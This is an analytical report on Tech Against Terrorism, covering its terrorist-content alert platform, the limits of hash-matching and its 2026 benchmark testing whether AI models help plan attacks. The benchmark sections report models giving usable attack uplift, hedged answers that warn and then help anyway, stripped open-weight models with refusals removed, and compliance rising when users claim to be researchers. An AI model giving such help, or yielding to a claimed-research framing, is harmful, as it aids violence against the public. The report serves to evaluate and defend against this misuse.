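# Tech Against Terrorism and the use of generative AI by extremists

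## What Tech Against Terrorism is and how it finds terrorist content

Tech Against Terrorism is a not-for-profit organisation in London that helps internet companies find and remove material made by terrorist groups. Adam Hadley is its founder and executive director. Its main tool, the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), finds links to terrorist material, emails the companies hosting it and keeps a copy. The staff include analysts who follow terrorist groups through publicly accessible channels, policy specialists, developers and data scientists.

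The organisation set out to help small companies in particular. A large social network can pay for moderators who read Somali or recognise a group's logo, but a file-sharing site with a handful of employees usually can't. Tech Against Terrorism's *Transparency Report* for the TCAP's first year gives another reason: if just one small company leaves a file up, everyone can still reach it. Terrorist groups exploit this by announcing a new video on a "beacon", a channel that followers know to check, and posting there a long list of links to copies stored on other sites. Of the 10,174 alerts that the TCAP sent in its second year, 6,526 went to 29 file-sharing services and only 99 to social media companies, according to that year's *Transparency Report*.

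### Origins and the UN's backing

Tech Against Terrorism's home page has the line "Disrupting Terrorism since 2015", but the organisation says on its "About" page that the United Nations launched it in 2016. The public launch came in 2017.

In December 2015 the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (UN CTED), the expert body that serves the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism committee, held a panel in New York with Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and Symantec. It invited ICT4Peace, a Geneva foundation, to moderate, and ICT4Peace dates its cooperation with UN CTED from that event. From April to December 2016 the two bodies ran a joint research project on how technology companies respond to terrorist use of their products. The project included workshops in Zurich, Kuala Lumpur and Silicon Valley and led to nine recommendations. When Hadley presented the interim recommendations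 in Geneva in January 2017, ICT4Peace listed him as its own speaker. Tech Against Terrorism was the second phase of the project. UN CTED's *Launch of "Tech Against Terrorism"* describes it as "a new initiative", launched in Brussels alongside RightsCon, a conference on human rights and the internet. The notice is undated, but its web address, which Tech Against Terrorism's *Supporting the tech industry in tackling the use of internet technologies* cites, contains the date 31 March 2017.

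A panel discussion took place in 2015, a research project followed in 2016, and an initiative called Tech Against Terrorism appeared in public in 2017. The company that runs it, the Online Harms Foundation, is newer. Companies House, the British company register, lists two directors, Hadley and a firm called QuantSpark Limited, both appointed on 2 November 2018. Hadley is also chief executive of QuantSpark, an AI company. His role there is relevant because Tech Against Terrorism both issues warnings about AI and offers AI detection tools to platforms, though it isn't evidence of bias.

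UN CTED helped start Tech Against Terrorism and still works with it. On 10 June 2025 Hadley and Natalia Gherman, the head of CTED, signed a memorandum on technical cooperation. UN CTED's account of the memorandum doesn't mention money, and Tech Against Terrorism's lists of funders include governments and companies but not the UN. The Security Council has "recognized" the organisation's efforts in four resolutions, two in 2017 and one each in 2021 and 2023. Its counter-terrorism committee did the same in the Delhi Declaration of October 2022.

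Tech Against Terrorism has at times claimed more from this recognition than its wording supports. In a slide presentation, it claimed that the Security Council had "mandated" it to engage with startups, and listed Resolution 2129 of 2013 as part of the mandate. That resolution came two years before the New York panel, and it instructed CTED to consult the private sector, not Tech Against Terrorism. Such recognition helps the organization gain access, but it doesn't let Hadley's analysts order a removal or require platforms to answer them.

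### Who pays

Canada paid for the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP). In March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the killing. Governments and companies then signed the Christchurch Call, a pledge to act against such material, and Canada announced about C$1 million for the TCAP that June. Public Safety Canada's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP)* records an agreement for C$1,155,622 starting in February 2020, which the department later raised to C$1,256,688 and extended to March 2022. Both entries list the "QuantSpark Foundation" as the recipient. For the second phase, the Government of Canada (2022) promised up to C$1.9 million, and Public Safety Canada's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP) Phase 2* records C$1,945,904 to the Online Harms Foundation from April 2023 to March 2026. That money was for an archive of terrorist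 material and a tool to help small companies manage their moderation decisions. The two agreements total C$3.2 million, slightly more than the C$2.9 million maximum given in Public Safety Canada's *Addressing violent extremist and terrorist use of the Internet*.

The European Commission supports Tech Against Terrorism Europe, a separate consortium project that helps smaller hosting companies deal with terrorist content and comply with the EU's regulation on it. *Tackling terrorist content online* (2023), a white paper written partly for that project, acknowledges the Commission's grant.

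Tech Against Terrorism's industry funding has come largely through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a body through which technology companies share signals about terrorist material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set it up in 2017 and made it an independent non-profit after the Christchurch attacks. It now has 39 members (GIFCT, 2026), and the seven that joined in 2025 include TikTok, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). To join, a company must ban terrorist activity in its terms of service, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights, among other things. GIFCT paid Tech Against Terrorism to coach applicants towards that standard. Tech Against Terrorism worked with companies one at a time, while GIFCT built tools for many at once (GIFCT, 2022). In 2022 it was coaching fourteen companies (GIFCT,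 2022), and it also checked whether existing members still met the criteria. The arrangement ended in 2024, after more than 50 platforms had received advice (Hadley, *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2024*).

The organisation lists Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom as other government contributors, and Hadley credits Australia's government with supporting a 24-hour emergency team. In *Tackling terrorism online in 2022*, Hadley (2022) also thanked the United States and New Zealand but did not say whether their support was financial. Companies pay for tailored services.

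Tech Against Terrorism says its income comes equally from democratic governments and the technology industry. Exact sums are available for Canada's contributions, but the statements about GIFCT, company fees and other governments don't include amounts, so an outsider can't use them to check the split. In late 2025, despite the industry funding, Hadley accused major technology companies of "a profound moral failure".

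Tech Against Terrorism offers three other services alongside the TCAP. In its free Mentorship programme, running since 2017, staff help companies improve their rules and procedures against terrorist use. The Trustmark accredits companies that work against terrorist activity while respecting human rights; the file-transfer company WeTransfer received one in October 2025. The Trusted Flagger Platform lets police and terrorism researchers ask companies to review material from designated groups.

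### One link through the TCAP

The TCAP covers a group's material only if a democratic state or a supranational body has designated the group as terrorist. It uses lists from the UN, the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It also covers publications banned by New Zealand, which brought the manifestos and livestreams of lone attackers into scope. In the first two years, analysts included material made by a group or its media arm, but not material supporters made in praise of the group. By the end of 2024, the TCAP covered 54 groups and individuals. It added the Taliban in August 2021, the month the group took over the government of Afghanistan, and Hamas and Hizballah in 2024.

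Suppose al-Shabaab, the Somali branch of al-Qaeda, releases a video. Its media arm uploads copies to several file-sharing sites and posts the links in its beacon channel. An analyst watching the channel may spot them. If not, a scraper, which copies posts from channels known for terrorist material, exports the chat, and a script extracts the links to other sites.

An analyst then has to verify the link, however it came in. The analyst checks whether al-Shabaab publishes through this channel and whether the video has the branding and other marks of the group's own productions. If the analyst can't attribute the video to a listed group, the analyst doesn't process the link further. Otherwise, the analyst records the group, the hosting site, the channel, the time, and whether the video contains graphic violence or personal information. The software computes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the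 file, and archives the file.

If the file-sharing site has registered with the TCAP, it then receives an email alert with the link, the name of the group and any warnings. In 2022 these emails went out in a single batch at 18:00 GMT each day, so the alert for a video found in the evening could go out almost 24 hours later. An unregistered site gets an introductory message and an invitation to register. The site decides whether to delete the video, block it in some countries, leave it up, or dispute the alert. Staff reply to disputes within seven working days. Meanwhile, the software keeps revisiting the link and marks it online or offline.

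The process has since become more automated. Hadley reported in 2024 that the organisation had developed a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to identify and classify terrorist content for alerting. The archive has also grown, to 53,990 files according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes*.

Analysts who watch these channels sometimes find what looks like a plan for an attack. They rate the threat low, medium or high based on the person's apparent intent and capability, and report every high threat to the police, whether or not the person belongs to a listed group.

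### What the figures count

The first two annual reports give the fullest figures. Tech Against Terrorism's *The Disruption Report* (2023) covers one later quarter, Hadley's review of 2024 gives running totals, and Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs* covers a single month in autumn 2025.

| Period | Links submitted | Alerts sent | Status when checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to November 2021 | 18,958 | 11,074 | 94% offline |
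| December 2021 to November 2022 | 18,995 | 10,174 | 82% offline |
| April to June 2023 | 2,736 | 2,030 | 84% removed |
| Launch to end of 2024 | over 55,000 | over 34,000 | not given |
| 15 October to 15 November 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | 26.3% still online |

Many links never lead to an alert. The material may already be gone, the hosting company may not have registered, or the staff may have no address to write to. Some links point to websites that terrorists run, where an email would be pointless.

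The figures in the alerts column depend heavily on how hard people look, so they don't measure harm prevented. The first two years produced nearly 38,000 links, which leaves roughly 17,000 for 2023 and 2024 together. Analysts then found 10,000 in a month, about fourteen times the average pace of the previous two years. The number rose because staff were testing whether there was an upper limit to what they could find, not because terrorist groups were publishing fourteen times as much. They concluded that there was no limit. They had also searched differently, typing keywords into major platforms. Social media, which accounted for about 1% of alerts in year two, was now one of the two main sources. That may reflect a real shift in where terrorists publish, or it may only reflect where the analysts were looking.

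The removal rates are also hard to interpret, because "offline" means only that the link no longer works. The site may have acted on the alert, the uploader may have deleted the file, or the file may have expired. Tech Against Terrorism credits its alerts, and is surely right about many links, but nobody has published a comparison with similar links that went unreported. The rates also depend on the age of the links. When staff checked all the first year's links in January 2022, 78% of those from the most recent month were offline, against more than 90% for every earlier month. The 2025 figure also comes from recent links, so comparing it with the first year's 94% would exaggerate any decline.

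Two archiving services, which preserve copies of web pages, account for part of the fall in the share of material offline between the first two years. They received 2,200 alerts in year two and took down 47% of the material. Without them, the share would have been about 92%.

A high removal rate also means less than it seems to if, as the organisation reasons, one surviving copy keeps a video accessible. Taking down eight links in ten may then leave the video as easy to watch as before, at least for a follower who has the full list. The figures don't measure how many people saw a video before it was removed, or whether its removal kept anyone from violence. They do show that a small team can find large quantities of official terrorist material with simple methods, and that links on most file-sharing sites are dead by the time the team checks them.

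### Objections on human-rights grounds

Civil-society groups have warned that reliance on automated tools leads to wrongful removals. Tech Against Terrorism replies that its own experts verify the material, and that companies can review the link before acting and dispute an alert. In year two, companies raised 36 disputes. All of them concerned errors by the software that monitors whether a link is still online, and none challenged the judgement that the material was terrorist. This is only mildly reassuring, because a small company has little reason to spend time defending a stranger's upload, and the uploader has no part in the process. The organisation planned an academic board to oversee alerts and hear appeals. It reported that it was setting up the board in its first annual report and again in its second, a year later.

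Another complaint concerns which groups the system covers. In year two the TCAP took in 18,048 links to Islamist material and 947 to far-right material. Tech Against Terrorism says much of the gap arises because jihadist groups post long lists of links under recognisable brands, while far-right groups tend to paste unbranded material straight into chats, often on sites that will not cooperate. But governments have also designated far fewer far-right groups. The organisation urges them to designate more, and has used New Zealand's bans to widen the TCAP's scope in the meantime. Relying on official lists keeps its analysts from deciding for themselves who is a terrorist, but it also means the system misses groups that governments have overlooked.

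Companies also treat the two kinds of material differently. In year two, 84% of the Islamist material went offline after an alert, compared with 61% of the far-right material. Even among video-sharing platforms, the figures were 91% and 44%. The starkest case is James Mason, an American neo-Nazi writer whom Canada lists as a terrorist entity. Of 105 alerted links to his material, 92% stayed online.

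Removing content can also destroy evidence, as Human Rights Watch argued in 2020, citing videos of war crimes that platforms had deleted. Tech Against Terrorism's archive is meant to address this by preserving each file and the details of where it came from. Outsiders could not yet use the archive in 2022. By the end of 2024, Hadley described the files as available to platforms and researchers through hash-sharing, which lets them check a file they already have against the collection but does not let a war-crimes investigator watch the footage.

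The hardest objection to answer is that no court reviews a link before Tech Against Terrorism emails the platform. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, coined the term "content cartels" for technology companies that make moderation decisions together without oversight. Tech Against Terrorism replies that its alerts are advisory, that the platform alone decides, and that the alerts rely on lists grounded in law. The figures give the first two points some support, since many companies do decline to remove material, and archiving services left up about half of what was reported to them. The third point is weaker, because designating a group does not settle whether hosting a particular video is illegal in a particular country. Tech Against Terrorism also informs platforms of the duties that some jurisdictions impose once a company has been told about terrorist content. A firm with two employees may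 feel it has little choice when it receives such an email from an organisation backed by the UN.

### Generative AI, guardrails and open-weight models

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, using patterns learned from very large collections of examples. In a 2023 briefing, Tech Against Terrorism warned that generative AI could defeat hash-matching, which recognises known files by their fingerprints. Guardrails are the training and filters that lead an AI model to refuse harmful requests, and the organisation's CT-AI Benchmark of 2026 tests how models respond to requests a terrorist might make. An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes as a file. Anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

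## The 2023 warning that AI could defeat the removal of propaganda

In November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism published a briefing called *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*. Its analysts had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from online spaces where terrorists and violent extremists share material. They found little evidence that terrorists were using the technology systematically and rated the immediate risk of wide adoption as low, but they expected the threat to grow in the medium to long term. In a forecast that made headlines, they said terrorists could use AI to vary their propaganda so much that hash-matching would become obsolete.

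### The cases behind the warning

In one case, a 360-message channel on a popular messaging app was devoted to racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi images, which allegedly came from an ordinary app in Google's Play Store. A group that gives technical advice to Islamic State supporters published a guide to using ChatGPT without compromising their security. Another Islamic State supporter claimed to have transcribed and translated a leader's message with an open-source AI tool. A pro-al-Qaeda outlet built posters around images that the analysts thought "highly likely" to be AI-generated. The briefing also covers imagery relating to Hamas. The Jerusalem Post reported that month that Hadley had seen a surge in AI-generated content around the Israel-Hamas war.

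The evidence for these cases is uneven. The guide exists, but it is evidence of interest in chatbots, not of propaganda made with one. The evidence for the transcription is the supporter's own claim, and the evidence for the posters is the analysts' judgement. Apart from the Hamas imagery, the cases involve sympathisers rather than a terrorist group's official media arm.

Tech Against Terrorism doesn't explain how its analysts decided that an item was AI-made. Someone judging by eye can mistake a heavily edited photograph for an AI image, and can easily miss a good AI image, so the true number could be higher or lower than 5,000. The briefing also doesn't give a total to compare the figure with. It describes the 5,000 items as a small fraction of all the terrorist material the organisation finds, which makes the problem sound minor, but the organisation's web summary calls them a fraction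 of "this kind of material" on the internet, which makes the problem sound much larger.

Press coverage added to the confusion. According to Mezha.Media's *How extremists use generative artificial intelligence for propaganda* (2023), Hadley told Wired that colleagues were finding about 5,000 examples a week. At that rate, they would have found well over 100,000 by the middle of 2024. But Tech Against Terrorism put its archive at just over 20,000 in its 2024 statement *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors*. Analysts may not archive everything they find, but it seems more likely that someone reported a total as a weekly rate.

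The 2024 figure is still four times the first one, though it is a running total and, like the TCAP's alert counts, partly reflects how much work the analysts did. In the same statement, the organisation said the threat landscape was "permanently altered" but acknowledged that terrorists' experiments might be in their infancy. Its response to a consultation by Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, was more restrained and repeated that it had found little evidence of systematic use.

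### Six things terrorists could do

Tech Against Terrorism also listed six ways terrorists might use generative AI. The version of the list in its explainer, *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, uses "could" for all six, which are possibilities rather than uses its analysts had observed.

| Feared use | What terrorists could do | What would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Media spawning | Turn one image or video into thousands of altered versions | Hash-matching and other automated detection |
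| Variant recycling | Remake old propaganda in "new" versions | Hash-matching against the original |
| Subverting moderation | Design versions specifically to get past existing checks | Whichever checks the platform uses |
| Fully synthetic propaganda | Create artificial speeches, images or interactive environments | Moderators' capacity to keep up |
| Automated translation | Put a text into many languages soon after its release | Language checks that people carry out by hand |
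| Personalised propaganda | Tailor messages to particular groups of people | Nothing in moderation directly; the aim is recruitment |

The cases in the briefing mainly concern translation and new images. None involved thousands of versions of one video, the use that most threatens hash-matching. In the same explainer, the organisation judged that extremists were mostly using AI to speed up work people were already doing.

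### How hash-matching works

Companies can share hashes, short strings of data that identify files, without revealing their users' personal information. *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, a report by Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells for Tech Against Terrorism Europe, describes two forms of hash-matching, exact and perceptual. With exact hashing, changing the colour of a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Perceptual hashing is based on the visible patterns in an image, so images that look alike get similar hashes.

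Suppose a terrorist group issues a poster. The software divides it into sixteen squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives the hash 1110 0110 0011 0001. A supporter then reposts the poster with a dark logo over the bottom right-hand corner, which changes the last digit to 0. If the platform counts hashes that differ in three digits or fewer as a match, it blocks the copy, which exact hashing would have missed.

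Now suppose the supporter asks an image generator for a new poster with the same slogan but a different scene, and its hash is 0011 1010 1001 0101. This differs from the original poster's hash in eight of sixteen places, about as many as the hashes of two unrelated pictures would. The message hasn't changed, but the software compares only light and dark, so it finds no match. Once an analyst has found the new poster and added its hash to the database, the software will catch copies of it too.

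Real hashes are much longer, but they have the same limit. Hash-matching has never recognised new works. Each time Islamic State released an official video, somebody had to identify it before any platform could block copies.

### Could AI "destroy" hash-sharing?

Hadley told Wired that if terrorists began using AI to manipulate imagery at scale, "this could well destroy hash-sharing as a ...". His reasoning is sound but limited. Moderators can review one video and let software handle a thousand copies of it, but they have to review each of a thousand videos that differ enough to have unrelated hashes. Generative AI makes such variants much easier to produce, since it can change the whole composition of a picture and keep its message.

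People were already making altered copies by hand in 2019. After the Christchurch attack, more than 800 visibly different versions of the gunman's video circulated, some of them from users who kept re-editing it to get past Facebook's detection. The alterations weakened that detection, but Facebook still blocked 1.2 million copies at upload in the first 24 hours and removed another 300,000 after users had posted them, as Macdonald and colleagues recount. So Facebook stopped four in five of the copies it found before anyone could see them, though the figures leave out any copies it never found.

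A newer example involving the same footage appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by Saltman and Gilmour (2025) for GIFCT and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Someone had covered the victims with cartoon characters, both to avoid detection and to make the killing look like a game. Saltman and Gilmour add that GIFCT's member companies had encountered altered and synthetic material designed to get past moderation before generative AI was widely used.

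The largest platforms would be hurt most if matching stopped working. Macdonald and colleagues quote the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote in 2020 that the "overwhelming majority" of what platforms identify automatically consists of copies of material that human moderators have already reviewed. Without matching, people or less reliable software would have to identify those copies.

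Other parts of moderation don't need a matching file. The TCAP works from links that analysts verify, so an AI-made video in an al-Shabaab beacon channel would go through the same steps as any other video. In its response to Ofcom, Tech Against Terrorism recommended that platforms detect links to terrorist-run websites and block the whole domain, because blocking single addresses is easy to get around. Platforms can also act against accounts, but this is difficult because most accounts that display a group's symbols belong to supporters, and a company often can't tell whether the group itself runs one.

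Saltman and Gilmour list further tools that work on new material. Logo recognition finds a group's emblem in an image, text classification looks for coded language or recruitment, and alternate-account detection estimates whether a banned user has come back under another name. In their view, many established measures still apply to AI-made content.

A large increase in AI-generated files could strain all of these methods, because there would also be many more links to check and doubtful cases for people to review. "Destroy" is therefore too strong a word for the effect on moderation as a whole, but it fairly describes what could happen to hash-sharing if terrorists produced enough sufficiently different versions.

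### AI-made propaganda since 2023

The range of AI-made material has clearly grown. In March 2024, *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* (Wells, 2024) still found relatively few signs that terrorists were exploiting generative AI. Wells drew on Tech Against Terrorism's briefing, so the paper is not an independent check on it. A year later, Saltman and Gilmour cited more refined AI images across official publications affiliated with Islamic State, as well as racist pop songs linked to the August 2024 riots in Britain. In Indonesia, deepfakes had reanimated the Bali bombers to urge viewers to carry out attacks.

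Official publications matter because the 2023 cases came mostly from sympathisers. Much of the other new material still comes from supporters or people with no group. A database built from the output of listed groups will miss much of this material, however good the matching software is.

Later writers disagree about how much has changed. The Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist media, published a 117-page study in November 2025 and announced a "new era of terrorism", as reported by Swindle (2025) in *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals*. The institute also argued that nobody can predict the biggest threats, a claim that is hard to test. CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics*, an article from a British centre for security research, is more cautious, arguing that AI has begun to alter extremists' methods but that the full effects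 may take years to observe. In 2026 Broekaret and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, still described terrorists as experimenting with new technologies.

These works document extremists of several kinds making propaganda with AI, but they don't establish what share of all propaganda this material forms, how many people watch it or whether it persuades anyone. Tech Against Terrorism's later figures have the same gap. In June 2024 Hadley told Wired that the organisation had archived tens of thousands of AI-generated images by far-right extremists. Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* repeats the remark without giving a total for comparison.

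GIFCT convened three working groups in 2025, with 178 participants from 40 countries, and devoted one of them to AI. That group concluded that generative models let extremists translate, refine and mass-produce material with less skill, often to evade moderation (GIFCT, 2025). It ranked recruitment as a less prevalent use than radicalisation or help with attacks. These rankings are informed judgements based on expert opinion, known cases and discussion within the group, not measurements. The group also found that countermeasures have gaps in language and regional coverage and risk removing lawful speech, and that small companies have too few resources. It found limited evidence on whether companies were using their safeguards enough or too much.

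The working group recommended a system for tracing coordinated campaigns across platforms, because AI makes it easier to spread many local versions of a message through small channels. Such a system would look for patterns in how material spreads, a task for which hash-matching is least useful. The group did not conclude, however, that hash-matching had failed.

Regulators and practitioners have continued to invest in hash-matching. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommended that certain services use it to detect terrorism content, a measure that still has to pass through Parliament. Ofcom also recommended separate technology to find child sexual abuse images that nobody has previously identified, which hash-matching can't do. An earlier Ofcom *Statement* (2026), from May, recommended hash-matching to detect intimate images shared without consent.

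Tech Against Terrorism offers platforms a hash-sharing service and has hashed 213,512 pieces of content. In describing that list, it calls hash-sharing against terrorism "relatively underdeveloped", with databases far smaller than those for child abuse images, which often hold millions of hashes. It complains there that companies and researchers share too few hashes, not that AI has made hashes worthless.

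This evidence suggests that matching is still useful, but doesn't prove it. A better measure would be the share of terrorist uploads that matching catches each year. The rates that platforms publish show how much they found before a user reported it, regardless of the tool used, so better classifiers could mask a decline in matching. In April 2025, Saltman and Gilmour were still calling for research that compares extremists' use of AI with similar activity without it.

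On the public evidence, the collapse that Hadley feared has not happened. Perhaps extremists haven't tried hard enough. Altering official propaganda may also make followers doubt it, because they, like the TCAP's analysts, rely on familiar branding and channels to know that a video is genuine.

### Using AI to find propaganda

Tech Against Terrorism proposed that platforms use generative AI to recognise terrorist material by its meaning, which would address the main weakness of hash-matching. It thought small companies without tools of their own had the most to gain. In 2024 it added that AI could help with counter-radicalisation.

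In the same week as the Wired interview, Tech Against Terrorism and Microsoft announced a pilot project. Microsoft, a founding funder of the organisation, would use the TCAP's collection to test and improve Azure AI Content Safety, its service for detecting harmful content. People would review whatever the system flagged. The partners planned to measure missed content, false alarms and bias, and to offer the tool to smaller platforms if it worked. They hoped to report initial findings in six months but do not appear to have published any, so the pilot is evidence only of what they hoped AI could do. By 2024 Tech Against Terrorism was referring to its "previous partnerships with Microsoft and Azure".

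Classifiers need to be very accurate because terrorist posts are rare. On a hypothetical platform with a million posts, 100 of them terrorist, a classifier that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags one innocent post in a thousand will flag about 1,000 innocent posts. More than nine in ten flagged posts will be innocent. A small team could check them all in an afternoon or two, but if the software deletes posts automatically, about a thousand users will lose lawful material.

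Macdonald and colleagues give examples of such errors. According to internal Facebook documents leaked in 2021, 77% of the Arabic-language content removed for promoting terrorism should have stayed up. In May 2021 Facebook deleted reports of Israeli forces storming the Al-Aqsa Mosque because the mosque's name was on a list of blocked hashtags. Syrian activists have lost pages that documented war crimes.

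Some of these failures are probably less likely now. Classifiers then struggled with sarcasm, dialect and languages other than English, and current language models handle all three much better. But even a model that interprets a video correctly can't always determine why someone posted it. EU law exempts material that people share for journalism, research, education or art, or to counter terrorism, so the same clip can be illegal on one account and lawful on another.

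Macdonald and colleagues conclude that companies can't fully automate effective moderation. Tech Against Terrorism Europe, summarising their work, warns that exclusively automated enforcement could harm marginalised groups and activists most. The researchers want people to judge context and users to have a real chance to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision.

They also see uses for AI that leave the decision with a person. Generative models could produce extra examples to fill gaps in a classifier's training data. Software could blur the worst parts of an image, or answer a moderator's questions about it, so that the moderator doesn't have to look at a killing to reach a decision.

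## The 2026 tests of whether AI models help plan attacks

The 2023 briefing dealt with material that extremists publish, which analysts can find, fingerprint and report. When someone asks an AI model for help with an attack, the request isn't published, so the TCAP has no link to send to a hosting company. If the model runs on the person's own computer, no company sees the conversation. Tech Against Terrorism therefore began testing the models themselves in 2026. It launched the CT-AI Benchmark at the United Nations in New York on 1 July with a pilot on 27 models, and ran it on more than 130 in October.

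Tech Against Terrorism paid for the benchmark from its own funds. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), its launch statement, describes the benchmark as the first built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse. Earlier safety tests had included terrorism as one category among several. Governments' reviews of new models concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, categories that don't include a plan to attack a crowd with a knife.

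### Capability and willingness

Hadley distinguishes a model's capability from its "disposition", or willingness to help. A model that can reason like a trained chemist can also reason about explosives, because both require the same knowledge. Hadley expects every leading model eventually to have enough knowledge to help a terrorist. Capability limits how much help a model can give, and disposition, which guardrails act on, determines how much of that help a particular user gets.

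Developers can improve guardrails between releases, so they can act on the results of a willingness test. Distinguishing willingness from uplift also explains why two models can look equally safe for different reasons. One may be able to give a useful answer but refuse, while another agrees to help but gives a useless answer. Making the second model more capable could be enough to make it dangerous. Hadley therefore recommends scoring willingness and uplift separately, though the launch statement gives only a single ranking.

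### How the pilot worked

Tech Against Terrorism drew up a list of about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 of them. All the prompts were English text. For each test, the testers asked one question and recorded one answer, without following up or trying to trick the model after a refusal.

Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight and four were closed, so users can reach those four only through a service the developer controls. The models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and ranged from small models to the largest flagships. Two of the open-weight models were stripped versions, which third parties had altered to remove their tendency to refuse and then posted for anyone to download. The testers included these as a worst case, alongside the ordinary versions.

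The testers also varied the user's stated purpose while keeping the technical content of the request the same. In one version the user stated a wish to cause harm, in another gave no harmful purpose, and in the third claimed to be a researcher.

The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 per model. If these were spread evenly over the 26 misuses, each model gave three or four answers per misuse, roughly one request asked in three ways. A model's result on any one misuse may therefore depend on very few questions.

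Hadley describes every figure from the pilot as a lower bound, because a real user can rephrase a question or keep pressing. That is fair, but other features of the design could make the figures too high. The stripped models raise the average, a grader may be too quick to call an answer useful, and the 26 misuses may not be typical of the full list. The pilot also counts help given to a self-described researcher as a failure, although some people who say this are telling the truth. Since every request was harmful, a model that refused everything would score best, and the results don't show how often a model turns away legitimate users.

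### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the useful help a model gives beyond what a person could gather from public sources in about the same time. Tech Against Terrorism measures it because critics of such tests often say the information is already on the internet.

To judge an answer, the testers give the same request to a software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The agent searches the web and gathers what a competent person could have found in a similar amount of time. A grader then compares the model's answer with the agent's findings and scores the difference. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the answer must also be accurate, because a confident but wrong answer would not help an attacker.

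As a harmless example, suppose someone asks how to repair an old clock, and the agent finds a manual covering seven of the eight steps. If the model explains the same seven steps, it provides no uplift. Uplift is the extra help it gives by supplying the eighth step or adapting the instructions to the owner's particular clock.

The result depends on how well the agent searches, because a poor search makes an ordinary answer look like uplift. If the agent runs on an AI model with guardrails, it may decline to collect the worst material, which would weaken the comparison in the cases that matter most. The method also compares two texts without having anyone try to use them. It can show that an answer contains more than a search would find, but not how much more it would help a real person carry out a task.

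Hadley writes that "we graded" the answers. In its launch statement, Tech Against Terrorism doesn't specify whether the graders were people or AI models, or how often two graders agreed on the same answer. An agreement figure would be useful because whether an answer is "usable" is a matter of judgement, and a slightly stricter grader could change the headline result by several points.

### What the models answered

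Out of every 100 answers, 57 were full refusals, 15 were hedged compliance, in which the model opened with a refusal or a warning and then gave the help anyway, and 28 were neither. About 32 of the 100 gave usable uplift, so around 11 of the 43 answers that weren't full refusals offered little that a search wouldn't. Since only 28 answers were neither refusals nor hedged, at least four of the 32 useful ones must have been hedged, and a tester who read only the opening sentence would have counted those as safe.

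On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources. Nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on. Only two of the 27 were stripped models, so at least 13 of the 15 and seven of the nine were ordinary ones.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research, a rise of 25 percentage points. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported this as a rise from 32% to 42%, which mixes two measures. The 32% is the share of all answers, whatever the stated purpose, that gave usable uplift, while the 42% is the rate of compliance with research requests. The article's introduction also misreports a third of answers as "about one-third of AI chatbots", although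 more than half of the models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources.

It isn't entirely clear what "compliance" covers in these percentages. If the prompts were split evenly among the three purposes and anything short of a full refusal counted as compliance, models would have had to comply with 70% of the prompts that gave no harmful purpose for the overall rate to reach 43%. With the same split, but without counting hedged answers, that 70% falls to 25%, which is between the rates for the other two purposes. This seems more plausible, although the name "hedged compliance" suggests that hedged answers do count.

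Hadley regards the effect of stated purpose as a structural weakness in the guardrails. A model can't check whether a user is a researcher, and a terrorist has no reason to be honest. But chemists, journalists and content moderators also ask about dangerous subjects, and a model would be much less useful to them if it didn't take their reasons into account. The 17% is harder to defend, since there is no benefit in helping someone who has announced a plan to hurt people.

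Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (how to avoid detection), planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Hadley attributes the gap to developers building guardrails around the questions they expected. Some of it may also arise because many people have innocent reasons to ask about knives or online privacy, though that can't easily explain the low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons.

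### How much the averages and rankings mean

The two stripped models make up only 7% of the sample, but they affect the average noticeably. Assume that every model received the same number of prompts, and that every answer in which a stripped model complied was useful. The calculation then runs as follows:

- An uplift rate of 32% across 27 models is equivalent to 8.64 models giving useful answers every time (0.32 × 27).
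- The stripped models, at 89% and 100%, account for 1.89 of that.
- The other 25 models account for the remaining 6.75, which is a rate of 27%.

So about 27% of the ordinary models' answers gave uplift, or somewhat more if some of the stripped models' answers were useless. If the stripped models complied equally often whatever the user's stated purpose, the same adjustment lowers the rate for the 25 ordinary models from 17% to about 11% when users openly declared bad intentions, and from 42% to about 38% when they claimed to be doing research. Ordinary models were therefore better at refusing openly malicious users than the published figure suggests, but a claim of research raised their rate by a larger proportion.

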